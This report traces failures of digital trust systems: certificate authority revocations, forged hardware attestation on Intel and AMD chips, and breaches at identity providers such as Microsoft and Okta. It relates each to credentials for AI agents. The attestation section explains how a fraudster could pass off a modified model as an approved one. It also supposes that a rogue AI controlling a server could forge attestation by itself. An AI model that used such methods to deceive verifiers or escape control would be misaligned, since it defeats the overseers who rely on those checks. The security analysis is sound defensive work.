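The Forum's rules give a CA 24 hours or five days to revoke faulty certificates, depending on the fault. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates automatically, discovered that it had not been checking CAA records properly. Its software could fail to recheck some domains when a certificate covered several and the original checks were more than eight hours old. The fault affected about three million certificates, 2.6% of its active certificates.

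Few of the certificates were dangerous. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) reports that, when Let's Encrypt found the fault, 445 had CAA records that forbade it from issuing them. In *Let's Encrypt*, a report on Mozilla's bug tracker, the Let's Encrypt representative jaas asked to be excused from revoking the rest. Mozilla replied that it does not grant exceptions, and that a certificate authority that breaks the rule must itself justify the decision.

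Let's Encrypt revoked 1,711,396 certificates (56%) by the deadline and left 1,336,893 in place, about two-thirds of which were still in use on websites. Let's Encrypt argued that revoking those would lead visitors to ignore warnings, or to look up how to turn off revocation checks and never turn them on again. Over the following weeks it revoked certificates as their owners replaced them. There were 685,234 left on 27 March and 124,940 on 4 May, and the last ones expired or were revoked on 29 May.

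DigiCert's error was more serious. One of its tests asked customers to create a subdomain from a random value with an underscore in front. Rowley, a member of DigiCert's staff, explained in the July 2024 report *DigiCert* that some of the company's software had left out the underscore since 2019. DigiCert told the public that this mattered only if the random value matched an existing subdomain, which was almost impossible. But a commenter on the report pointed out that some companies let members of the public create subdomains under the company's own domain, and block names that start with an underscore so that nobody can use them to obtain certificates. Without the underscore, a stranger could have passed DigiCert's test and received a certificate for such a company's domain.

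The error affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, and DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke them. Alegeus, an American company that processes healthcare payments, went to court, saying it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients. Less than four hours before the deadline, the court temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. Within an hour of receiving the order, DigiCert gave all affected customers up to five days.

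The court order was only part of the reason. In a second report under the same title, Rowley (2024, *DigiCert*) described talks with browser makers earlier that day about hospitals, telecommunications networks and other critical services. DigiCert also found that many customers had missed its emails or mistaken them for phishing, and that most had no automatic way to replace a certificate. It revoked the last of the 83,267 certificates on 3 August.

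*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) explains that DigiCert would be in contempt of court if it obeyed the browser makers, and would run a small risk of removal from trust stores if it obeyed the court. A reader replied that leaving Alegeus's certificates in place for a few days endangered nobody, because Alegeus had ordered them legitimately. That is a fair point about Alegeus, but CAs worried that other customers would copy it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides for a March 2025 meeting, calls such orders "an existential threat" and suggests obliging CAs to contest them.

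Neither CA was dealing with a known attacker, which made delay easier to defend. But websites would need to replace their certificates just as fast if an attacker had stolen the CA's key. Let's Encrypt's customers, who mostly used automatic software, replaced more than 1.7 million certificates in under 48 hours, while DigiCert needed five days to replace a twentieth as many. After its incident, Let's Encrypt proposed a protocol that would let a CA tell a website's software to replace a certificate early. DigiCert still did not support this protocol in 2024.

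### Why Symantec took 21 months to remove

Replacing every certificate from a large CA is a much bigger task than either of these. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar within days of learning about the forged Google certificate because relatively few websites depended on it. Many more depended on Symantec, which owned the VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust brands. In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla forum drew attention to some questionable Symantec certificates. According to the Chrome team's account, reproduced in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017), Symantec first reported 127 bad certificates, but the number grew to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four other organisations cause certificates to be issued, and had not supervised those organisations properly.

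Symantec had issued more than 30% of the website certificates that were valid in January 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox performed. Google thought the second figure overstated the likely disruption, but still considered it too risky to remove Symantec immediately. Thousands of websites would have had to find a new CA quickly, and some needed Symantec's old roots because older devices recognised few others. Users who saw many warnings would have learned to click past them, and if only one browser had acted, people would have blamed that browser.

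In March 2017, Google proposed gradually lowering the maximum age of the Symantec certificates Chrome would accept, from 33 months to nine. After months of public discussion, it chose fixed dates instead, which *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) sets out. In April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Symantec had to start logging all its certificates in CT. In October 2018, it would reject all certificates from Symantec's old systems. Google passed over several earlier Chrome releases, partly because many companies freeze website changes at the end of the year. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome removed trust in the old certificates in stages.

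The final cut-off came 21 months after the forum post. For most of that time, Chrome accepted Symantec's certificates even though Google had publicly lost confidence in the company's practices. Google could justify this because it was dealing with negligence. If someone had stolen Symantec's keys, the same timetable would have left users exposed for well over a year.

### How CT dates made it easier to drop Entrust

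By 2024 browser makers had a gentler method. That June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blamed a misreading of the Forum's rules, and described the faulty certificates issued after it tried to correct the mistake as "non-security related".

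Chrome accepted Entrust certificates issued up to 11 November 2024 until they expired, and rejected any issued later. Customers had over four months' notice, and then up to 398 days before their last Entrust certificate expired. Cloudflare reported that Entrust stayed in the business by having another CA, SSL.com, supply certificates.

Mozilla had rejected a cut-off date for DigiNotar because the intruder might have backdated forged certificates. Chrome set one for Entrust, but relied on timestamps signed by Certificate Transparency logs. To backdate a certificate, an attacker would also have needed false timestamps from the logs.

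The same method could limit the damage after a theft. Browsers could keep accepting certificates logged before the theft and reject later ones, so that honest websites would stay accessible while they changed CA. This would require establishing when the theft happened, and if the key had been weak from the start, no date would be obviously safe. Software that ignores CT timestamps could not apply the cut-off.

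### The power of the browser makers

There is good evidence that these reforms improved on 2011. An attacker can no longer use a secret certificate against an up-to-date version of Chrome or Firefox without also compromising the logs. Browser makers removed two large CAs without cutting off most of those CAs' customers. They also enforce the logging rule against CAs they otherwise trust. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* counted 16 CAs that, in one week, had issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected because of faulty log data.

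But all of this works because a few browser makers can refuse to accept a CA's certificates, and no CA can stay in business for long without their acceptance. Google has the most influence. In 2017 it treated the Symantec timetable as a "product-level decision" and bypassed Chrome's usual approval process. Markham, who worked on the matter for Mozilla, had proposed removing the oldest Symantec certificates four and a half months before Google's date. He told Mozilla's community that Google's date would apply by default, because if Firefox acted first, it would bear the risk of broken websites.

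CT itself depends heavily on Google. Chrome once required every certificate to have a timestamp from a Google log, and Hardenize welcomed the end of that rule because it had made Google's logs a single point of failure. Google still decides which logs Chrome recognises, and *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) confirms that Mozilla recognises the logs on the Chrome project's list. Other developers have built the list into their applications, and Google doesn't know who they all are. DigiCert warned customers in 2026 that Google planned to break these applications on purpose, for up to four hours at a time, so that their developers would notice before the old list stopped working for good.

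An intruder who could alter the updates that Google sends to Chrome could add a false root, recognise a false log or empty the block list. Even blocking the updates would weaken Chrome's protection, because Chrome no longer requires CT timestamps after 70 days without a fresh list of logs. That rule prevents old copies of Chrome from rejecting legitimate websites.

Browser makers are still better holders of this power than the CAs were. Four companies maintain separate trust stores, so one company's error need not affect everyone. Fina's certificates did not work in Chrome, Firefox or Apple's software because, of the four companies, only Microsoft had accepted Fina as a CA. Mozilla debates the removal of CAs in public, and outsiders can read much of the code in Chrome and Firefox. But nobody can distrust a browser maker for all its users at once, as a browser maker can distrust a CA. Users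 would have to notice the problem and install a different browser.

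## 2018 to 2025: attestation hardware whose proofs could be forged

A website certificate links a name to a key but does not show what software is using the key. Attestation, a signed report of what a machine is running, could show this, and some designers of agent credentials want to include it. A bank could then check an operator's claim to be running an approved agent. But researchers have repeatedly forged such reports since 2018, sometimes with software alone and sometimes with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

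### How remote attestation works

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that shields a program's memory even from the machine's administrator. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that this feature can stop a cloud company from seeing what its customers compute on its machines. The customers rely on the chip's manufacturer for that protection. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one.

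Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe AMD's system, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip contains a secret number, the root seed, and calculates a private signing key from it. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a virtual machine starts, a small security processor inside the chip measures it by hashing the initial contents of its memory.
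3. The virtual machine requests a report. The security processor fills in the measurement, the configuration and the version numbers of the chip's own software, known as firmware, and signs the result.
4. The verifier downloads AMD's certificates and checks the signatures from the report up to AMD's root key.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved software, and checks that the firmware is recent enough. If both are in order, it can admit the virtual machine or send it secrets.

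For an AI agent, a genuine report could show which program started and on which chip. If the measurement covered the model's weights (the numbers that determine its responses), the report could also identify the model.

Like any other credential, the attestation report cannot show that the agent behaves well. It describes only what the machine loaded at the start, and an approved agent could receive a malicious instruction a minute later. The report also does not identify who runs the machine. In Intel's draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) acknowledge that attestation alone cannot confirm that a machine belongs to the cloud company that claims to operate it.

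### Foreshadow and SGAxe

Modern processors save time by starting work that may turn out not to be needed. When that work is discarded, it can leave traces that reveal secret data. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) used this weakness to extract attestation keys from Intel's SGX. The attack worked on Skylake and Kaby Lake Core processors, and an attacker with administrator rights could carry it out with software alone. With a stolen key, the researchers got a remote verifier to accept their code as a genuine enclave, even though it was running outside SGX and under their full control.

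SGX's privacy features made the theft more damaging. Intel had designed them to prevent anyone from linking a report to the chip that signed it, so a verifier could not pick out the reports signed with a stolen key. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that one compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all SGX machines.

Intel revoked the keys that Foreshadow had exposed and added defences. Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020) then presented another software attack, SGAxe, in *CacheOut*. They extracted keys from a fully updated machine that Intel classed as trusted, and Intel's own attestation service accepted reports signed with those keys. They also set up a Twitter bot that would sign reports for anyone, including people without SGX hardware. They knew of no criminal use of the attack, but it left no traces in ordinary logs.

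### How manufacturers replace compromised keys

After SGAxe, Intel planned to fix the processors with an update and then invalidate all earlier attestation keys. It still uses this kind of recovery for flaws that software can fix. Owners install the update, and Intel issues new certificates and new data that verifiers use to tell updated machines from outdated ones. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* dates a recent round, for flaws in TDX, to February 2026.

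AMD makes the signing key depend on the firmware version. For each of three layers of firmware, the chip starts with a seed and hashes it repeatedly. The number of repetitions depends on that layer's version number v, which runs from 0 to 255:

value for version v = the seed after 255 − v rounds of hashing

Version 4 firmware therefore works with a value hashed 251 times, and version 3 with one hashed 252 times. Someone who steals version 4's value can hash it once more to get version 3's, but cannot practically reverse the hash to get version 5's. If AMD fixes a flaw and raises the version number, an attacker who controls the old firmware should be unable to sign reports for the new version. AMD's earlier chips had a single unchanging key. Shen and Qin note that an attacker who stole it could forge reports for any version, and that no firmware update could fix this.

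Neither method helps if verifiers keep accepting old versions. CyberLink, which makes the Blu-ray player PowerDVD, accepted outdated SGX machines because it thought making customers install updates was impractical. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers ran PowerDVD on one of these machines and extracted the attestation keys.

Unless a verifier asks for the newest data, Intel's service also supplies the older data for 12 months after Intel discloses a flaw. A verifier that uses this default could treat a machine without the fixes from the February 2026 round as up to date until 10 February 2027.

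### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory and its motherboard. The attacker has to open the machine, but the equipment is cheap.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted a signing key and forged SGX reports |
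| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Gained access to protected memory and defeated AMD's attestation |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel key and forged SGX and TDX reports |

The attacks exploit how these chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result until the key changes. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker watches encrypted values pass between the processor and memory and works out what some of them stand for.

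Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven in Belgium, interferes with the memory instead. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or put old data back. The redirection begins only when the attacker flips a switch, so startup checks miss it. According to *A $50 'Battering RAM' Can Bust Confidential Computing*, the attack breaks AMD's attestation even on machines with no other vulnerability.

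The WireTap attack took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. WireTap used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain whose members must pass attestation, and obtained a secret that the network gives its members.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) did the most damage to attestation. The researchers took a key from a machine with Intel's highest trust status. In both SGX and TDX, this key certifies the keys that sign reports. With it, they could sign any report they liked, on any computer. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's check at the highest level.

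The researchers also tested software for running AI on Nvidia's graphics processors, which have their own attestation system. They passed the attestation check by presenting an Nvidia report from a different computer while their workload ran with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's technology, but did not report obtaining the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

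Neither manufacturer can fix the affected servers with an update, because the encryption circuits are part of the processor. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers resisted this type of attack by varying the encryption every time they wrote to memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this protection on servers so that it could protect one terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

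Both companies replied that their protection does not cover physical attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated Intel's position on the two earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix. That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where the customer already relies on the cloud company to keep strangers away from the machines, but it does not protect a verifier who distrusts the machine's owner from these attacks.

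### A software attack on AMD servers in 2026

In May 2026 Shen and Qin published an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that requires no physical access. It combines two flaws. The first, which AMD disclosed in 2021, is in code that AMD cannot change after making the chip. Anyone who controls the machine can reinstall old firmware and use this flaw to run their own code on the security processor. AMD's versioned keys initially limited the damage, because the attacker obtained only the values for the oldest version.

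The second flaw removes that limit. AMD had prevented software from reading the root seed, but not from altering the part of the chip that stores it, which allowed the researchers to work out the seed. From the seed, an attacker can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, including those AMD has not yet released, so raising the version number again would not help.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the exploit of the first flaw a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on modern firmware. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the second flaw because an attacker has to exploit the first one beforehand. This does not address the researchers' main finding, which is that an attacker can go back to firmware from before the fix, extract the seed, and forge a report that gives the current version. AMD's next two generations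 have an additional check that blocks the first step. A cautious verifier could refuse all reports from Milan chips, but that would also shut out their honest owners.

The researchers list two other 2026 attacks on SEV-SNP, Fabricked and StackWarp. AMD has responded to such attacks with updates that carry higher version numbers.

### One chip's key and the manufacturer's root

In each case where researchers could forge reports at will, they had taken a key or seed from an individual chip. The SGAxe bot showed that someone with one such key can use it on behalf of any number of machines. But reports from other chips remain genuine, and the manufacturer can revoke the stolen key's certificate if it learns of the theft. Intel's current reports also identify the chip, so a verifier might become suspicious if one processor appeared to be running thousands of agents. An attacker could make this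 less obvious by extracting keys from several processors.

Someone could extract a key from a second-hand processor months or years before its next owner installs it, as Elod pointed out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum. The new owner can reset the machine to give it a new identity, but the thief still has the old key, so verifiers have to reject the old identity.

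Theft of the manufacturer's root key would be much worse. The thief could certify keys for chips that do not exist, each with its own identifier, and every verifier that trusts that manufacturer would accept them. As at DigiNotar, nobody would have a full list of the forgeries to revoke. Replacing the root would require new certificates for every genuine chip certified under it. None of the researchers obtained a manufacturer's root key.

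Attackers could also target a service that checks attestation reports for others, such as Microsoft's Azure Attestation. A verifier that uses Azure Attestation accepts Microsoft's signed answer without checking the chip's signature itself. Someone who controlled such a service could approve machines that had no attestation hardware, but would deceive only the verifiers that relied on the service.

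### When the operator owns the machine

Suppose a bank admits only agents that run an approved model, and a fraudster wants to use a modified one. The fraudster buys a server and extracts its key, with no guards to get past and no time limit. The modified model can then run on any ordinary computer, while the fraudster uses the key to sign reports that give the approved model's measurement. The bank finds a valid signature, a manufacturer's certificate, the right measurement and recent firmware.

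Attestation is therefore weak evidence when a determined operator owns the hardware, although it still makes cheating harder. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in existing products, whose developers had adopted the technology so that users would not have to trust the operator. They showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's ecosystem, could see users' transactions and trade ahead of them without being detected.

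A rogue AI would need human help to install an interposer, but it could carry out the Milan attack without help if it had gained administrative control of a suitable server and could rewrite the server's firmware remotely. This is an inference from the access that Shen and Qin required, and there is no public record of an AI doing it.

A verifier could ask for evidence that the machine is in a secure data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that, among the largest cloud companies, Microsoft and Amazon add their own signatures to attestation. Google did not do so for ordinary protected virtual machines, so a report from its cloud looked the same as one from a home laboratory running Google's published firmware. The draft by Bronk and colleagues would fill this gap with a signed statement linking a particular Intel chip to a named owner. Benny_Intel,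 a moderator on Intel's forum, has announced the first version of a tool for preparing these statements.

This makes physical attacks harder but requires the verifier to trust another issuer. All the blockchain networks that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Secret Network now admits machines in Microsoft's cloud automatically and requires approval for other machines. A similar rule for AI agents would favour operators who rent from a few large companies. An intruder who could sign ownership statements for one of those companies could also pass off a machine located elsewhere as part of that company's data centre.

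The intruder's false statements could also stay valid for years. The draft provides no revocation channel within the attestation process, so verifiers depend heavily on expiry dates. It recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool sets them to five years by default. By comparison, website certificates will be limited to 47 days from 2029.

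## 2020 to 2026: attacks on Okta, Microsoft and other identity providers

A forged login token is easier to use than a forged website certificate, because the attacker does not have to divert anyone's traffic and can use the token from anywhere to log in to an application as the person it names. Capable attackers have targeted the identity providers that sign these tokens. Since 2020, intruders have stolen signing keys, broken into a provider's support systems and taken tokens that users had given to other software.

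### How single sign-on works

With single sign-on, an employee logs in once with an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID, and can then open email, file storage, payroll and other applications without a separate password for each. The process usually runs as follows:

1. The employee opens an application, which sends their browser to the identity provider.
2. The provider checks the employee's password and a second factor, such as a code or a hardware key. It skips this step if the employee has logged in recently.
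3. The provider signs a token that names the user, the provider and the application, and gives an expiry time.
4. The browser delivers the token to the application, which checks the signature against the provider's public key and then checks the other details.
5. The application opens a session and gives the browser a session cookie, so that the employee does not have to repeat the process on every page.

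The application checks only the token, so it accepts a valid one even if the employee never typed a password. A thief can also copy most tokens and session cookies to another computer and use them to impersonate the employee.

Unlike website certificates, login tokens have no public log. Providers sign a new token at almost every login, and a public list of them would reveal who used which service and when. A company therefore cannot look up tokens forged in its employees' names, and has to notice odd activity in their accounts instead. Tokens often expire within hours, but a thief with the signing key can make more.

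### SolarWinds: keys stolen from customers' own servers

In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, Orion. The US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

Many organisations that used Orion also ran their own login servers and had set up cloud services to accept the tokens these servers signed. According to Microsoft (2020), the attackers used the infected update to enter an organisation's network and then gained administrator rights. They could then take the key that signed the organisation's tokens and forge tokens for any existing user, including the most powerful administrators. The forged tokens worked on the organisation's own systems and in any cloud service that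 trusted the key.

The forgeries named real users and carried genuine signatures, so the applications accepted them. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* recommended comparing the application's login records with those on the organisation's login servers, because a normal login appears in both and a forged token appears only in the application's. This works only if the organisation has kept both sets of records and can trust the ones on its own servers.

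Microsoft had received an internal warning about the weakness. ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft employee, had identified it and overseen a fix for the New York Police Department. Harris left in August 2020, frustrated that the company had not acted. The attackers later took data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. They did not always need SolarWinds. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* mentions investigations into similar token abuse at organisations where nobody had found affected SolarWinds software.

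Each of these keys belonged to a single organisation, so the attackers had to break into every victim's network separately. In 2023 another group obtained a key that belonged to Microsoft.

### Storm-0558: a key that opened almost any Exchange Online account

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts. The review describes the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage. The group's victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Google's researchers have linked at least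 one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group that stole SecurID secrets from RSA in 2011.

Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook mailboxes, and had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced these keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped the replacements that year after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic system to alert the responsible teams that an old key was still active.

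A consumer key should not have given access to government email, but Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, accepted tokens signed with either consumer or business keys. Microsoft had published its current keys of both kinds in one list at customers' request, without adequately updating the software that checked tokens. The key and this flaw together gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange Online account. The group could also have entered other applications that trusted the key, but Microsoft found no sign that it had, and thought the group had limited itself to reduce the risk of detection.

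The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. It paid for a premium licence that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries. They saw anomalies on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft initially assumed that the intruders had stolen a password or compromised a device, and did not discover until 26 June that they were signing their own tokens. In Britain, investigators following Microsoft's early advice spent two days collecting victims' devices, which had nothing to do with the attack.

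Once Microsoft understood the problem, it quickly ended the attack by invalidating the key and clearing stored data derived from it. Almost immediately, it saw Storm-0558 try to regain access by phishing. Microsoft could also identify the forgeries, because its own systems no longer signed anything with that key. DigiNotar never managed to identify its forgeries this way, since its intruder had used keys that were in daily use. But Microsoft's logs typically went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before the published date of 15 May.

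Most victims depended entirely on Microsoft to learn what had happened. The Commerce Department did not have the premium licence, and Microsoft could not give the department detailed logs because it had never collected them. Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, and learned about the intrusion only when the FBI contacted him a month later.

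When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer to break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not publicly correct the statement for six months. The Board considered an unexplained key theft far more serious than an explained one, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed it. Microsoft also could not rule out the theft of other keys.

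The Board called the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It based this partly on a comparison with other cloud companies, each of which had some protection that Microsoft lacked. Changing keys automatically, for example every month, shortens how long a stolen key works. Using separate keys for each customer limits how many customers a stolen key exposes. Where it can, Google also records each token it issues and checks the record when the token comes back, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid.

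The Board noted that this last method cannot protect outside services that rely on the provider's logins. Google can look up a token that someone presents to Gmail, but another company's application can check only the signature. A shop that admits an agent because of a third party's signature is in the same position.

### Okta's support systems, 2022 and 2023

An identity provider's support staff need some access to customers' systems to help customers who are locked out or have other login problems. Attackers have used that access twice at Okta without compromising its signing keys.

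The 2022 breach began at Sitel, a contractor that supplied some of Okta's support engineers. Okta (2022) said its security team received an alert on 20 January, when someone tried to add a password to a Sitel engineer's account from a new location. Staff suspended the account 70 minutes later and told Sitel, which hired investigators. Okta did not tell its customers, who found out on 22 March when a hacking group called LAPSUS$ published screenshots taken from the engineer's computer.

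Okta then announced that the breach might have affected up to 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total, because Sitel employees had opened that many customers' systems during the five days when the attackers had access to Sitel. In April, Okta (2022) summarised the final investigation, which found that the attackers had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes, opened only two customers' systems and failed to change any settings or reset any passwords. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022), Okta explained that a support engineer could trigger a password reset but could not choose the new password, so an attacker would also have needed the user's email account. Okta admitted that it had made an error in January and should have pressed Sitel harder for information.

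The 2023 breach did more harm. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), written by Okta's chief security officer, gives the company's account. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the password of an account that could read customers' support cases. An intruder probably got the password by compromising the employee's Google account or a personal device. From 28 September to 17 October, the intruder could open files that customers had sent to Okta's support staff.

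Some of these files were recordings of a browser's traffic, which Okta's staff requested to diagnose faults. The recordings could include the session cookie of the administrator who made them. A thief with that cookie could take over the administrator's session without the password or the second factor. The intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers and used stolen cookies to take over sessions at five of them.

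One of the five was the security company BeyondTrust (2023). An administrator there uploaded a recording on 2 October, and within 30 minutes someone was using the cookie in it from an IP address in Malaysia. The administrator had logged in with a hardware key, one of the strongest methods available, but the intruder did not need the key once they had the cookie. A rule that BeyondTrust had added kept the intruder out of the main control panel. The rule did not apply to Okta's programming interface, so the intruder used that to create a user whose name imitated BeyondTrust's own service accounts. BeyondTrust's staff disabled the account before the intruder could use it. If they had missed it, Okta would have kept signing genuine tokens for the fake account.

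Okta took more than two weeks to accept that the problem was its own. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach*, 1Password accepted Okta's assurances and began to investigate its own employee. BeyondTrust did not accept them and kept pressing Okta. Meanwhile, Okta's investigators looked for people who had opened files through a support case. They missed the intruder, who had gone directly to a list of files, which the software logged as a different kind of event. On 13 October BeyondTrust supplied an internet address the attacker had used. Okta found the compromised account three days later and disabled it on 17 October.

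Cloudflare, another of the five, discovered the attack on its own on 18 October. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), the company's staff complained that they had detected the intruder more than 24 hours before Okta warned them. Cloudflare responded quickly but failed to replace some of the stolen credentials, and TechTarget later reported that it had disclosed a further intrusion stemming from the same breach.

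Okta first said the intruder had taken data from fewer than 1% of its more than 18,000 customers. At the end of November, Krebs on Security (2023) reported Okta's admission that the intruder had also copied the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users. Such a list is useful for phishing because many of the people on it are likely to be administrators. An outside forensic firm later confirmed Okta's conclusions and, according to Okta, found no further malicious activity.

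### The Entra flaw of 2025

In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-Jan Mollema found a way to impersonate almost any user of Microsoft's Entra ID, at almost any organisation, without stealing a key. He explains how it worked in *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025).

Microsoft's services sometimes need to act for a user when they communicate with one another. Exchange, for instance, could obtain an "Actor token", signed by Microsoft and valid for 24 hours. Exchange then put this token inside a second, unsigned message that named the user it was acting for. Anyone who held an Actor token could therefore impersonate any user in the same tenant, which is one customer's separate area of Entra ID.

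An older Microsoft interface for managing users, called Azure AD Graph, failed to check that both parts named the same tenant. Mollema obtained an Actor token in a test tenant, wrote another tenant's identifier in the unsigned part, and expected a refusal. The interface returned the other tenant's data. To attack a particular company, someone would have needed three things:

- an Actor token from a tenant of their own;
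- the company's tenant identifier, which is public;
- the internal number of one of its users. Microsoft assigned these numbers in sequence, so an attacker could have guessed one within minutes or hours.

From there, the attacker could have looked up the company's top administrators, impersonated one of them and taken over the tenant, including its email and cloud servers. The attacker could have spread faster through guest accounts. When a company invites an outsider as a guest, its directory stores that person's internal number from their home tenant. An attacker inside one company could have used those numbers to enter the guests' own companies, then found more guests there and repeated the process. Mollema estimated that someone could have gathered within minutes the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. This is a projection, since Mollema tested the steps only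 in tenants where testing was permitted. The separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments have their own signing keys, so an attack that began in the public cloud probably would not have reached them.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Microsoft published a security notice, which The Stack called "bare-bones", on 4 September, and Mollema published the details on 17 September. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 10, the highest possible score.

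Nobody is known to have used the flaw in an attack. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records, but customers could do little to confirm this because neither issuing an Actor token nor reading data through the old interface created a log entry. Changes were usually logged, with the name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange beside an administrator's address. Mollema published a search for this pattern, which could reveal an intruder who had altered something but not one who had only copied a company's directory.

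This flaw and the one that Storm-0558 exploited have the same basic cause. Microsoft's software checked that a token's signature was genuine but not that the token was valid for the account. A minor key or token could therefore give access to accounts far beyond its intended range.

### Delegated access: Salesloft Drift

People can also let one application act for them in another. The second application gives the first a token, which often lasts much longer than a login session and works when the user is away. Anyone who collects many of these tokens can enter many organisations' accounts.

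The sales-software company Salesloft held tokens that gave its chatbot, Drift, access to clients' Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Intruders had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025 and later stole Drift's tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, which cut off legitimate users of the chatbot as well as the intruders.

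Salesforce's signing systems worked correctly and issued the tokens to an application that its customers had approved. Attackers then stole the tokens from that application. An AI agent that works in its user's accounts needs the same kind of delegated access, so a company that runs agents for many customers could accumulate a similar store of tokens.

### The 2026 phishing campaign against single sign-on accounts

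In January 2026 the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have compromised single sign-on accounts at Okta and Microsoft. UpGuard's *Okta Suffers Alleged Breach According to Dark Web Reports* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had broken into Okta's internal systems, and Okta said its platform remained secure.

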